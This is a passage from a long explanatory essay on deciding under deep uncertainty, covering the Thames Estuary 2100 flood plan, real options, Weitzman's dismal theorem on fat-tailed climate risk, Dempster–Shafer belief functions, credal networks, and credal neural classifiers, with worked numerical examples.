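| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |

The 2012 plan favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer, so the agency kept all of them open until the decision. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than in 2012, partly because of inflation and because defences are wearing out faster than expected.

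The 2023 update requires the new barrier, or whatever replaces it, to be working by 2070. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that senior officials now think a replacement may be needed between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. The engineering institution IET gives the cost in that report as at least £20 billion, which is more than the Environment Agency's estimate for the entire plan, though the two figures may use different prices. In the same month, the agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page.

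The 2023 update allows thirty years between the decision and a working replacement. If the officials are right and the work still needs thirty years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, not in 2040. Monitoring has partly worked, since the agency knows about the problem decades before the barrier is likely to fail. But the warning may have come too late for the planned timetable, as in the flood wall example when sea level rise accelerates. The 2021 review had already listed the barrier's future closures as something the agency needed to understand better.

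### What is it worth to wait?

Keeping several options open until 2040 is valuable only if the agency will know more by then. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why this flexibility belongs in a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a planner can develop a valley now or leave it alone, and can't undo the development. If she replaces every uncertain future benefit with its average, she will develop too readily, because she ignores the chance to learn that the valley is worth more undeveloped. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an opportunity to invest to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy something later. A company that builds a factory gives up its option to invest later, and should count the value of that option as part of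 the factory's cost.

For example, a company can build a plant today for 100 and earn 20 at once, or wait a year. Next year it will learn whether the plant is worth 150 or 70. If it waits, it can still build for 100, but it loses the 20. The discount rate is 10%, so the company divides next year's amounts by 1.1.

| | Plant is worth 150 | Plant is worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −100 + 20 + 150/1.1 = 56.4 | −100 + 20 + 70/1.1 = −16.4 |
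| Wait | (150 − 100)/1.1 = 45.5 | 0 |

If p is the probability of the good outcome, building now has an expected value of 72.7p − 16.4 and waiting has 45.5p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, and waiting is better below that. A company that asked only whether the plant was worth its cost would build whenever p was above 0.225. At p = 0.5, it would build and gain 20 on average, although waiting would gain 22.7.

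If experts put p anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, both choices are E-admissible. Under Gamma-maximin the company waits, because the lowest expected value over that range is 13.6 for waiting and 5.5 for building now. It also waits under minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. The company's largest possible regret is 10.9 if it waits, which occurs when the plant turns out well, and 16.4 if it builds now, which occurs when the plant turns out badly.

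The case for waiting in this example depends on building being irreversible and on news arriving next year. If the company could sell a bad plant for 88 or more, building now would never be worse than waiting. Without the news, building a year later would be worth 10.9 less than building now, however valuable the plant turned out to be. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns against relying on science to remove all the relevant uncertainty. Someone who keeps waiting for a better forecast may be giving up the 20 every year for nothing.

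Delay can also do irreversible harm. At p = 0.5 the advantage of waiting is only 2.7, so the company should build now if delay would cause expected damage of 3. A flood agency is often in this position, because a flood during the wait could do far more damage than a premature wall would cost. It can sometimes avoid choosing between building now and waiting by spending a little to keep an option available. The Thames plan, for example, includes money to secure land for future defences, which costs much less than building them.

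### Do these methods lead to better decisions?

Kwakkel and colleagues cite a 2015 evaluation by Parker and others, in which users found that scenario discovery summarised a large number of simulations clearly and liked being able to analyse trade-offs. This is good evidence that the method helps people discuss a decision, but weaker evidence that it helps them choose a better plan.

RAND's work on terrorism insurance is a more direct case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress offered to share the losses from very large attacks if insurers resumed cover. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to continue the programme. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

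RAND's analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs to test whether the federal terrorism insurance programme saved taxpayers money. The two that mattered most were the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 2001, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The programme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, and Congress renewed the programme.

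This is RAND's account of its own work, and Congress might have renewed the programme anyway. The two agencies could also have reached the same answer with an ordinary forecast if they had assumed Congress would pay almost any share above zero. The method added a systematic search that found the assumption on which the answer depended.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing agencies that used these methods with similar ones that didn't, over a period long enough to include some bad years. Lempert and colleagues report that many other water agencies have taken up robust decision making, but we can't tell from that whether their customers have had fewer shortages. The Thames plan offers some evidence that regular reviews change what planners do, since two deadlines moved by 10 and 15 years. A government could also have revised a fixed plan, but without a schedule for doing so or a list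 of indicators to check.

### Hidden probabilities and shared errors

Critics object that the methods still rely on probabilities, which are hidden in the choice of futures. Suppose analysts sample the change in rainfall evenly between −20% and +20%. A quarter of their futures will have a drop of 10% or more. If they sample between −30% and +10%, half will. A plan that is vulnerable to drought will fail in more futures in the second sample, even though the evidence about rainfall is the same.

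The same question applies to the Californian result. Its 60% failure rate is not a 60% chance of failure, because it depends on which futures were sampled. If the three conditions account for all of the failures, at least 120 of the 200 futures had a 10% drop in precipitation, so most of the sample was dry.

An average across futures also depends on how analysts divide up those futures, as the farmer's equal weighting did. If the town's analysts split the driest future in their table into four equally dry versions, desalination would move from the lowest average to the highest.

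When experts cannot agree on the odds, a good approach is to identify the conditions in which a plan fails instead of estimating how often it will fail. Planners can then work out how probable those conditions would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. If extra storage costs 20 and would save 80 in a long drought, it is worth buying when the chance of such a drought is above 1/4. Two experts who put that chance at 0.3 and 0.7 can agree to build it. If they put it at 0.1 and 0.7, their disagreement affects the decision, and planners still need a view about the odds or a rule for choosing without them.

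The methods also take time and money, because they require building a model, running it many times and holding workshops. Kwakkel and colleagues add that once analysts fit their models to one description of the problem, changing that description is hard and often expensive. Both robust decision making and adaptive pathways therefore work best when people broadly agree on what the system is and which outcomes matter, but RAND's own definition of deep uncertainty includes cases in which they don't.

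The most serious weakness is that thousands of runs of one model can all share the same mistake. If the Californian model left out pumping by farmers in a neighbouring valley, all 200 futures would leave it out too, and sampling more futures would not reveal the danger. Analysts can reduce this risk by using several models based on rival theories. Kwakkel and colleagues mention a study of policies against home-grown terrorism that used three models, each with a different explanation of why people become terrorists. A policy that works in all three is less likely to depend on one theory's mistake, though it could still fail for a reason missing from all of them.

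## Can cost-benefit analysis cope with fat-tailed catastrophe?

Governments deciding how much to spend on cutting greenhouse gas emissions use cost-benefit analysis more often than scenario planning, which looks for the conditions in which a plan fails. Cost-benefit analysis weights each outcome by its probability and compares a policy's expected benefits with its cost. Very unlikely outcomes usually add little to the total, but they can dominate it if the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Some economists think this is true of climate catastrophe.

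### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a distribution covers extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if the probability of exceeding a level falls exponentially or faster as the level rises, and fat if it falls more slowly. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming over this century, chosen so that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C.

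| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 22% | 16% |
| 4.5°C | 10% | 10% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Between 10°C and 20°C of warming, the thin tail shrinks by a factor of about 150, while the fat tail shrinks by a factor of only 2.4. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution is right.

When data are scarce, we should generally expect fat tails because we are unsure how spread out the distribution is. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0, and its standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a value below −6 is about one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1 and 2.3% if it is 3, which averages to about 1.1%. Nearly all of that 1.1% comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3.

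A mixture of two bell curves still has thin tails. But if the data put no upper limit on the spread, the mixture includes ever wider curves, and the forecast becomes a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. With ten observations and no prior view about the spread, the chance of a result more than four estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 32,000 if we knew that the estimated standard deviation was exactly right. More observations bring the forecast closer to a bell curve, but the far tail stays fat no matter how many there are.

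### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) works out how this affects cost-benefit analysis. Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, with today's consumption equal to 1. The argument has four steps.

1. Utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η), so the value of one more unit of consumption, its marginal utility, is C^(−η). The number η is called relative risk aversion, and economists often set it near 2. At that value, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.
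2. Let β be the weight that people give to future welfare. The most they would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is β × E[C^(−η)].
3. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The amount in step 2 is then β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. With β = 1, η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1 and about 3,000 when s is 2.
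4. Now suppose we must estimate s from n observations. For large s, its probability density falls only like 1/s^(n+k), where k reflects prior knowledge. The formula in step 3 grows like e^(η²s²/2), which eventually outgrows any power of s. The average over all values of s is therefore infinite.

The Student-t forecast for y, the logarithm of consumption, gives the same result. Its density falls as a power of |y| as y goes to minus infinity, while marginal utility, e^(−ηy), rises exponentially.

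John Geweke had shown in 2001 that expected utility can fail to exist in such models. Weitzman extended the result well beyond the normal distribution and called it the dismal theorem. The theorem holds for any positive β, so placing less weight on the future doesn't avoid the problem. Weitzman concluded that climate economists' long dispute over discount rates may matter less than the dispute over catastrophe.

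The theorem, read literally, implies that society should give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman rejected that reading. He thought the infinity was a symptom of the underlying problem, and that removing it would leave an answer that depends on guesses about the worst outcomes.

### Putting a price on civilisation

Weitzman himself removed it by setting a floor on consumption, below which civilisation ends. The floor depends on a number v, which measures how much consumption people would give up to lower the risk of that happening. For an individual's own death, v is about 100, which means someone would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. For the end of civilisation, he thought v should be much higher, but he couldn't say how much.

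With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + v) of today's consumption, or about 1% when v is 100. The share of consumption worth paying to remove a catastrophe of probability q is then vq/(1 + vq).

| v | q = 0.5% | q = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% |

Weitzman gave the 83% figure for v = 1,000 and q = 0.5%, and the other figures follow from the same formula. Only the product of v and q matters, so a tenfold error in v, the value of civilisation, distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in q, the probability of losing it.

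The floor also creates a problem for simulations. When v is 1,000, marginal utility at the floor is about a million, compared with 1 today. A 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the floor therefore adds about 100 to expected marginal utility. Yet a simulation with 1,000 random runs would miss that outcome about 90% of the time. Weitzman therefore wanted modellers to oversample the worst scenarios, including those with losses of 99% or more.

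### Which premise is wrong?

The theorem requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010, a draft of his 2011 article) shows that, with η above 1, this implies we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

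Pindyck rejected the same premise and calculated what happens without it. In his model, consumption is 1/(1 + T) after warming of T degrees, so with η = 2 marginal utility is (1 + T)². He then held marginal utility constant above some temperature. The table applies his formulas to the two distributions above. Higher numbers mean that cutting emissions is worth more.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
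|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| never | 13 | infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending, because it gives a higher chance of warming between 3°C and 4.5°C. This is a good reason to doubt that a fat tail alone justifies spending more. But the fat-tailed answer still depends heavily on where the limit is, which is less reassuring about cost-benefit analysis. Pindyck's damage formula is also only an illustration, since it implies that one degree of warming halves consumption, which has not happened.

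Nordhaus also questioned whether the tail is fat enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction x of its normal level shrinks like x^κ as x approaches 0, expected marginal utility is finite whenever κ is greater than the coefficient of relative risk aversion, η. He estimated κ from output declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found about 4.2 for all large declines, but only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for declines above 70%. He concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were implausibly high. But he compared η with κ + 1 instead of κ. Adding 1 is correct for the exponent of the density, but he had estimated the exponent of the cumulative distribution. If the lower estimate is right, expected marginal utility is finite for η = 2 but infinite for η = 3. The most extreme observations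 all come from Liberia, and a country in crisis can receive food and aid from abroad, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

Another reply is to limit the losses. Nordhaus cites work by Christopher Costello and others showing that the theorem fails if climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has an upper limit. He derived a limit from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. The correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature in that record gives about 11°C per doubling, which overstates the effect of the gas because warming also released carbon dioxide. Nordhaus suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

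Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows the limit on the damage. Suppose each degree of warming lowers the logarithm of consumption by 0.3. With η = 2, marginal utility at 12°C is then about 1,300 times its level without warming. If each degree lowers the logarithm by 0.5 instead, the multiple is about 160,000. Limiting the temperature therefore removes the infinity but leaves most of the uncertainty about the damage.

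Nordhaus's objection about policy is the most useful for practical decisions. The theorem values a guaranteed unit of future consumption, but no climate policy delivers one. If a policy cannot prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally bad with or without it, so they give no reason to adopt it. The case for a policy depends on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, which the theorem does not address.

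Antony Millner reviewed these replies in 2013. He found the objections about policy and fat tails unconvincing, because one can extend Weitzman's model to meet them, but he accepted the objection about utility. That leaves open how a society should value a catastrophe. Millner showed that under some ways of combining individual welfare, a society can count a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though every member's utility is bounded. He also thought standard welfare functions deal badly with changes in population, and proposed an alternative that gives catastrophes less weight.

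Pindyck also objected that climate change competes with other catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism and pandemics. If there were twelve such threats and avoiding each was worth 10% of output on its own, avoiding them all would take 120% of output, so the amount worth paying for each must fall. A smaller effect raises that amount, because the other threats make the future poorer and further losses more painful. Weitzman replied that a few other threats might deserve the same treatment, but that this is no reason to leave climate change out.

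### How likely, and how bad, is extreme warming?

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that climate sensitivity was likely between 2 and 4.5°C. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 studies and put the chance that it exceeds 7°C at about 5%. After allowing for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from thawing soils, he assumed a 5% chance that it exceeds 10°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 20°C. Nordhaus objected that averaging upper limits exaggerates the tail, because combining studies that use different data should narrow the estimate.

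The evidence has since moved towards Nordhaus's position. The IPCC's 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4°C and put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C, which implies a roughly 5% chance of a value above 5°C. This weakens Weitzman's numbers but not his theorem, which holds for any finite amount of data. A 5% chance is also not small by ordinary standards. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) notes that the IPCC calls outcomes with a probability below 5% "extremely unlikely", a label that would also cover most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes.

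Lower emissions also reduce the chance of extreme warming. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, estimated that, assuming a fat tail, the chance of eventually warming by 10°C or more is 3.2% if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 0.83% if they settle at 500.

Economists put such figures into integrated assessment models, which link emissions, climate and the economy. The best known is Nordhaus's DICE. In the version Weitzman examined, 10°C of warming reduced output by only 19%. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman conceded that fat-tailed temperatures alone make little difference when damages are this mild. Nordhaus had not meant the damage formula for such high temperatures, but the model still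 applied it to them.

*A tale of tails* (2011) adapted a model to allow thin, intermediate or fat tails both for climate sensitivity and for how steeply damages rise. More recent models routinely run thousands of simulated futures. Kevin Rennert and colleagues did this in 2022 to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Their average was $185, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $44 to $413. But they counted damage only to farming, health, energy use and coasts, so their average doesn't include the collapse that worried Weitzman.

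Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal used the smooth model to add ambiguity aversion to the analysis of climate policy. They found that ambiguity aversion raises the value of cutting emissions, in some plausible cases by a large amount.

### Would another decision rule help?

Changing the decision rule does not remove the infinity. Under Gamma-maximin, an act's lower expectation is infinitely bad if any distribution in the credal set gives it an infinite loss. If the set contains only normal distributions with a standard deviation up to some limit, everything is finite, but raising that limit from 2 to 3 increases the worst-case figure in step 3 from about 3,000 to about 66 million. With η = 2, Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences assign an infinite loss even when the standard deviation is known.

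The theorem is therefore a reason to choose utility functions carefully, and in particular to choose the value of the worst outcome openly, but not a reason to give up expected utility. Weitzman even suggested that ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary here, because expected utility already implies strong aversion to an unknown spread.

Even with a bounded utility function, experts can disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose their estimates range from 0.05% to 0.5%, and v is 1,000. A policy that costs 2% of consumption and removes the whole risk is worth buying if the probability is above about 1 in 49,000, so all the experts can support it. If the policy removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to about 0.2%, which is within the range of their estimates, so they would disagree about whether to buy it.

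## What can replace a single probability inside an AI system?

Software that reads X-rays or sorts insurance claims usually gives each possible answer one probability. That number doesn't show how much data it is based on, so an estimate from three cases can look the same as one from three thousand. Researchers have proposed replacements that distinguish the two, including belief functions, networks of probability ranges, and neural networks that predict a credal set (a set of probability distributions).

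### Belief functions

The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that he wanted people to be able to assign part of their belief to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among the members.

A mass function m does this. It gives each set of possibilities a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to 1. For Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow, m({red}) = 1/3 and m({blue, yellow}) = 2/3. Blue and yellow get no mass of their own, because nothing is known about how the 60 balls divide. Denœux (2026), in *Exercises on Lecture 1*, uses a version of this urn to teach the theory. Two numbers then follow for any event A:

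- Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass of the sets that overlap A.

Bet III in Ellsberg's example wins on red or yellow. The set {red} lies inside that event and {blue, yellow} only overlaps it, so the belief is 1/3 and the plausibility is 1. For bet II, which wins on blue, they are 0 and 2/3. On all four of Ellsberg's bets, belief and plausibility equal the lower and upper expectations from the urn's credal set, so someone who ranks bets by belief makes the choices in his example. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Judea Pearl defends interpreting belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, so a belief of 0 in blue doesn't mean that blue is unlikely.

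Every belief function defines a credal set, which contains all the distributions that give each event at least its belief. Some credal sets, however, don't correspond to any belief function. Suppose an urn holds balls of three colours, and you know only that no colour makes up more than half of them. The lowest probability of each colour is 0, and the lowest probability of each pair of colours is 1/2. A belief function with these values would need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, which adds up to 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. Belief functions are easier to store than general credal sets, but they can't represent some simple constraints like this one.

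Possibility theory, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, is a related and even simpler approach in which an event is as possible as its most possible outcome.

### Dempster's rule of combination

In 1981, three papers at an AI conference in Vancouver presented Shafer's theory as a way for computers to reason under uncertainty. Expert systems, programs that imitated specialists, had to combine evidence from several sources, and Dempster's rule offered a formula for it:

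1. Multiply each mass from the first source by each mass from the second.
2. Assign each product to the possibilities that the two sets share.
3. Discard the products whose sets share nothing. Their total, K, measures the conflict.
4. Divide the remaining masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose one witness is reliable with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6, and both report that a gate was open. Each report puts mass equal to the witness's reliability on "open" and the rest on the set {open, shut}. The reports do not conflict, and Dempster's rule gives "open" a belief of 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92.

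The two reports must rest on distinct evidence. If a program counted the first witness's report twice, belief would rise from 0.8 to 0.96 without any new evidence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has formal methods for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer had only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesians also have to judge when to apply their methods. That is fair, but a Bayesian who writes out a full joint distribution makes the judgement explicit, so others can check it.

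### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh published the best-known objection to the rule. Doctor A thinks a patient has meningitis, with probability 0.99, or a brain tumour, with probability 0.01. Doctor B thinks it is concussion, with probability 0.99, or a brain tumour, with probability 0.01. The products are:

| | B: concussion | B: tumour |
|---|---|---|
| A: meningitis | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
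| A: tumour | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 |

The rule discards 0.9999 of the mass and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, so the tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely, becomes certain. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a probability of 0.1 or one in a million.

One reply is that the inputs are at fault. Doctor A gives concussion a probability of exactly 0, and doctor B does the same for meningitis. If both are infallible, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities and multiplied in the two opinions as independent evidence would reach the same conclusion. If each doctor instead has a 1% chance of being unreliable, 1% of each doctor's mass moves to the set of all three diseases, and Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015. At 5% the tumour gets 0.011,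 so the exact discount hardly matters here. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that such discounting does not fix the rule itself when the conflict remains high, and that no theory determines in advance whether to trust its result.

A second reply, which Haenni made in 2005, is that the problem lies in how Zadeh modelled the case. R Project's *Zadeh Example* follows this reply and assumes only that at least one doctor is right. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets a mass of 0.9801 and the tumour alone gets 0.0001, which is a sensible answer. *DSmT*, whose approach competes with Dempster's, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem instead of Zadeh's. The assumption can also weaken a conclusion on which the doctors agree. If both gave meningitis 0.99 and the tumour 0.01, belief in meningitis would fall to 0.98, whereas Dempster's rule would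 raise it to 0.9999.

Other researchers changed how Dempster's rule treats conflict. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several versions on masses of 0.9 and 0.1. Yager's rule moves all the conflict to the full list of diseases, so 0.99 of the mass represents ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule moves each conflicting product to the pair of diseases that produced it, which puts 0.81 on the pair made up of each source's favoured disease. Philippe Smets preferred not to rescale, and treated the conflicting mass as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the list. A program that uses Dempster's rule should at least report K, because a value of 0.9999 is a good reason to question the sources.

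### Credal networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those that depend on it, and a table gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A credal network replaces these probabilities with credal sets, which are often simple ranges.

Suppose the farmer's harvest depends on the season. The probability p of a wet season is between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability a of a good harvest is between 0.8 and 0.9 if the season is wet, and the corresponding probability b for a dry season is between 0.2 and 0.4. Then

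P(good harvest) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If we hold any two of these quantities fixed, the result changes in a straight line with the third, so its lowest and highest values occur at the ends of the ranges. There are eight combinations of ends to check:

| | a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | a = 0.8, b = 0.4 | a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | a = 0.9, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

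The probability of a good harvest is therefore between 0.38 and 0.75. If we then learn that the harvest was good, the probability that the season was wet is p × a divided by the figure in the table. It ranges from 0.24/0.52 ≈ 0.46 to 0.63/0.69 ≈ 0.91. The lowest value now occurs at b = 0.4, whereas the lowest probability of a good harvest occurred at b = 0.2, so each question requires its own search.

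The number of combinations grows quickly. A chain of 20 yes-or-no variables has 39 ranges, and so about 550 billion combinations of their endpoints. We can avoid listing them in a chain by working out the range for each variable in turn. Polynomial methods, whose running time grows manageably with the size of the network, also exist for yes-or-no variables in any polytree, a network with at most one path between any two variables. But Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for trees whose variables take three values, so no known method is fast in every case. For general networks, *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) places the problem in a harder class, NP^PP. Roughly, solving it means searching through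 the combinations when even checking one is a hard calculation. *CREPO* (2021) points out that ordinary Bayesian networks, by contrast, become easy when the diagram is simple enough.

These results concern the worst case. Cozman (2013), in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, found that exact answers are feasible for medium-sized networks, particularly polytrees. Another approach is to weaken the usual independence assumption, which is that choosing one end of each range gives an ordinary Bayesian network. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning one variable leave the range for another unchanged. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) finds that this makes many otherwise intractable questions practical to answer, though the resulting ranges can be wider.

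### Classifiers that return several labels

A classifier assigns a label to a case, such as a disease to a photograph of a leaf. A credal classifier predicts a credal set over the labels and then applies a rule such as maximality, so it can return more than one label.

One simple method, from Peter Walley, adds a few imaginary records to the real ones and lets them have any label. Suppose three earlier leaves looked like this one, two with rust and one with mildew. With two imaginary records, the probability of rust is between 2/5 and 4/5, so the classifier returns both labels. If there were 30 earlier leaves, 20 of them with rust, the proportion would be the same, but the extra evidence would narrow the range to between 0.63 and 0.69, and the classifier would return only rust.

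Returning two labels is useful only if someone can act on it. If a correct answer scores 1 and a pair containing the correct label scores 1/2, returning a pair scores the same on average as picking one of its two labels at random. The benefit is knowing which leaves to send to a laboratory.

### Neural networks that predict credal sets

Many recent systems build on ensembles, which are several networks trained separately for the same task. Suppose five networks give rust probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. An ordinary ensemble averages them to 0.6, the same result as if all five had given 0.6. A credal predictor can keep the range from 0.3 to 0.9. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) covers sets of this kind, whose corners are the individual models' predictions.

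Training several networks takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using relative likelihood, which compares how well different models explain the data. For example, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, a 0.5 chance of heads makes the data 44% as likely as the best-fitting chance, 0.7, does. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the figure is 0.03%. A set of all models that reach 10% would include 0.5 in the first case but not in the second. Hofman and colleagues report strong results in detecting unfamiliar inputs and in balancing coverage of the truth against the size of the sets. They also apply the method to CLIP, a large model that links images and text, for which building credal sets had been infeasible.

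Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, train a single network to predict a belief function. One of their tests uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Ten classes form 1,023 possible sets, so the researchers use only the ten single classes and 20 groups of classes that look alike. For each photograph, the training target is 1 for every set that contains the true class and 0 for the others. To pick one class, they divide the mass of each set equally among its members, which gives a central distribution called the pignistic probability.

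The table compares this network with an ensemble of five networks and a single ordinary network. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The detection score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| | Random-set | Ensemble | Ordinary |
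|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 0.0484 | 0.0482 | 0.0669 |
| Calibration error, ImageNet | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.400 |
| Detection, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 94.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| Detection, ImageNet against objects outside its classes | 60.4% | 55.4% | 54.3% |

The random-set network usually performs better than the other methods, but seldom by much. The researchers trained every method with the same basic setup and did not tune each one, so the others might do better with tuning. They also report that the ensemble of five networks takes almost 7,000 times as long per image. It should take only about five times as long as a single network, so most of that gap probably comes from the implementation.

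These figures are also weak evidence about the credal sets, because calibration error uses one probability per image and so tests the central distribution. The sets do widen on unfamiliar images. The range for the most likely class has an average width of 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on house numbers, but on the harder ImageNet test the widths barely differ, at 0.24 for familiar images and 0.27 for unfamiliar ones. Checking whether a set contains the true probabilities is hard, because a photograph normally comes with one label, not a distribution.

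Researchers also measure the size of a set of probabilities in different ways. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) uses Shannon entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. A common measure subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. With two labels, a probability range of 0.3 to 0.7 for one label scores 0.12 and a range of 0 to 0.4 scores 0.97, although both are 0.4 wide. A hospital that refers uncertain cases to a doctor could therefore refer different patients depending on whether it measured width or the difference in entropy.

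### Comparison with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the main alternative to credal predictors for returning several labels. The user sets aside some labelled cases and uses them to choose a cutoff so that the returned set will contain the true label, for example, 90% of the time. This works with any classifier, but the guarantee holds only on average across cases and requires new cases to resemble the ones set aside. Credal predictors offer no such guarantee on their own. Manchingal and colleagues add conformal prediction to their network to obtain one, but they do not compare the two approaches, so their results do not show which is more useful.

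A credal set contains information that a list of labels lacks. Suppose spraying a leaf crop costs 10 and saves 40 if the disease is rust, so spraying is worthwhile when the probability of rust is above 1/4. A conformal set of {rust, mildew} doesn't show whether the probability is above 1/4, but a credal set that gives rust a range from 0.4 to 0.8 does, and so is enough to justify spraying.

### Language models

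A language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) replaces this distribution with a belief function, so a model could put mass on {Tuesday, Thursday} without dividing it between the two days. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has too many subsets to list, so the designers have to choose a limited number of them, as with images. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) uses credal sets to expose gaps in language models' calibration.

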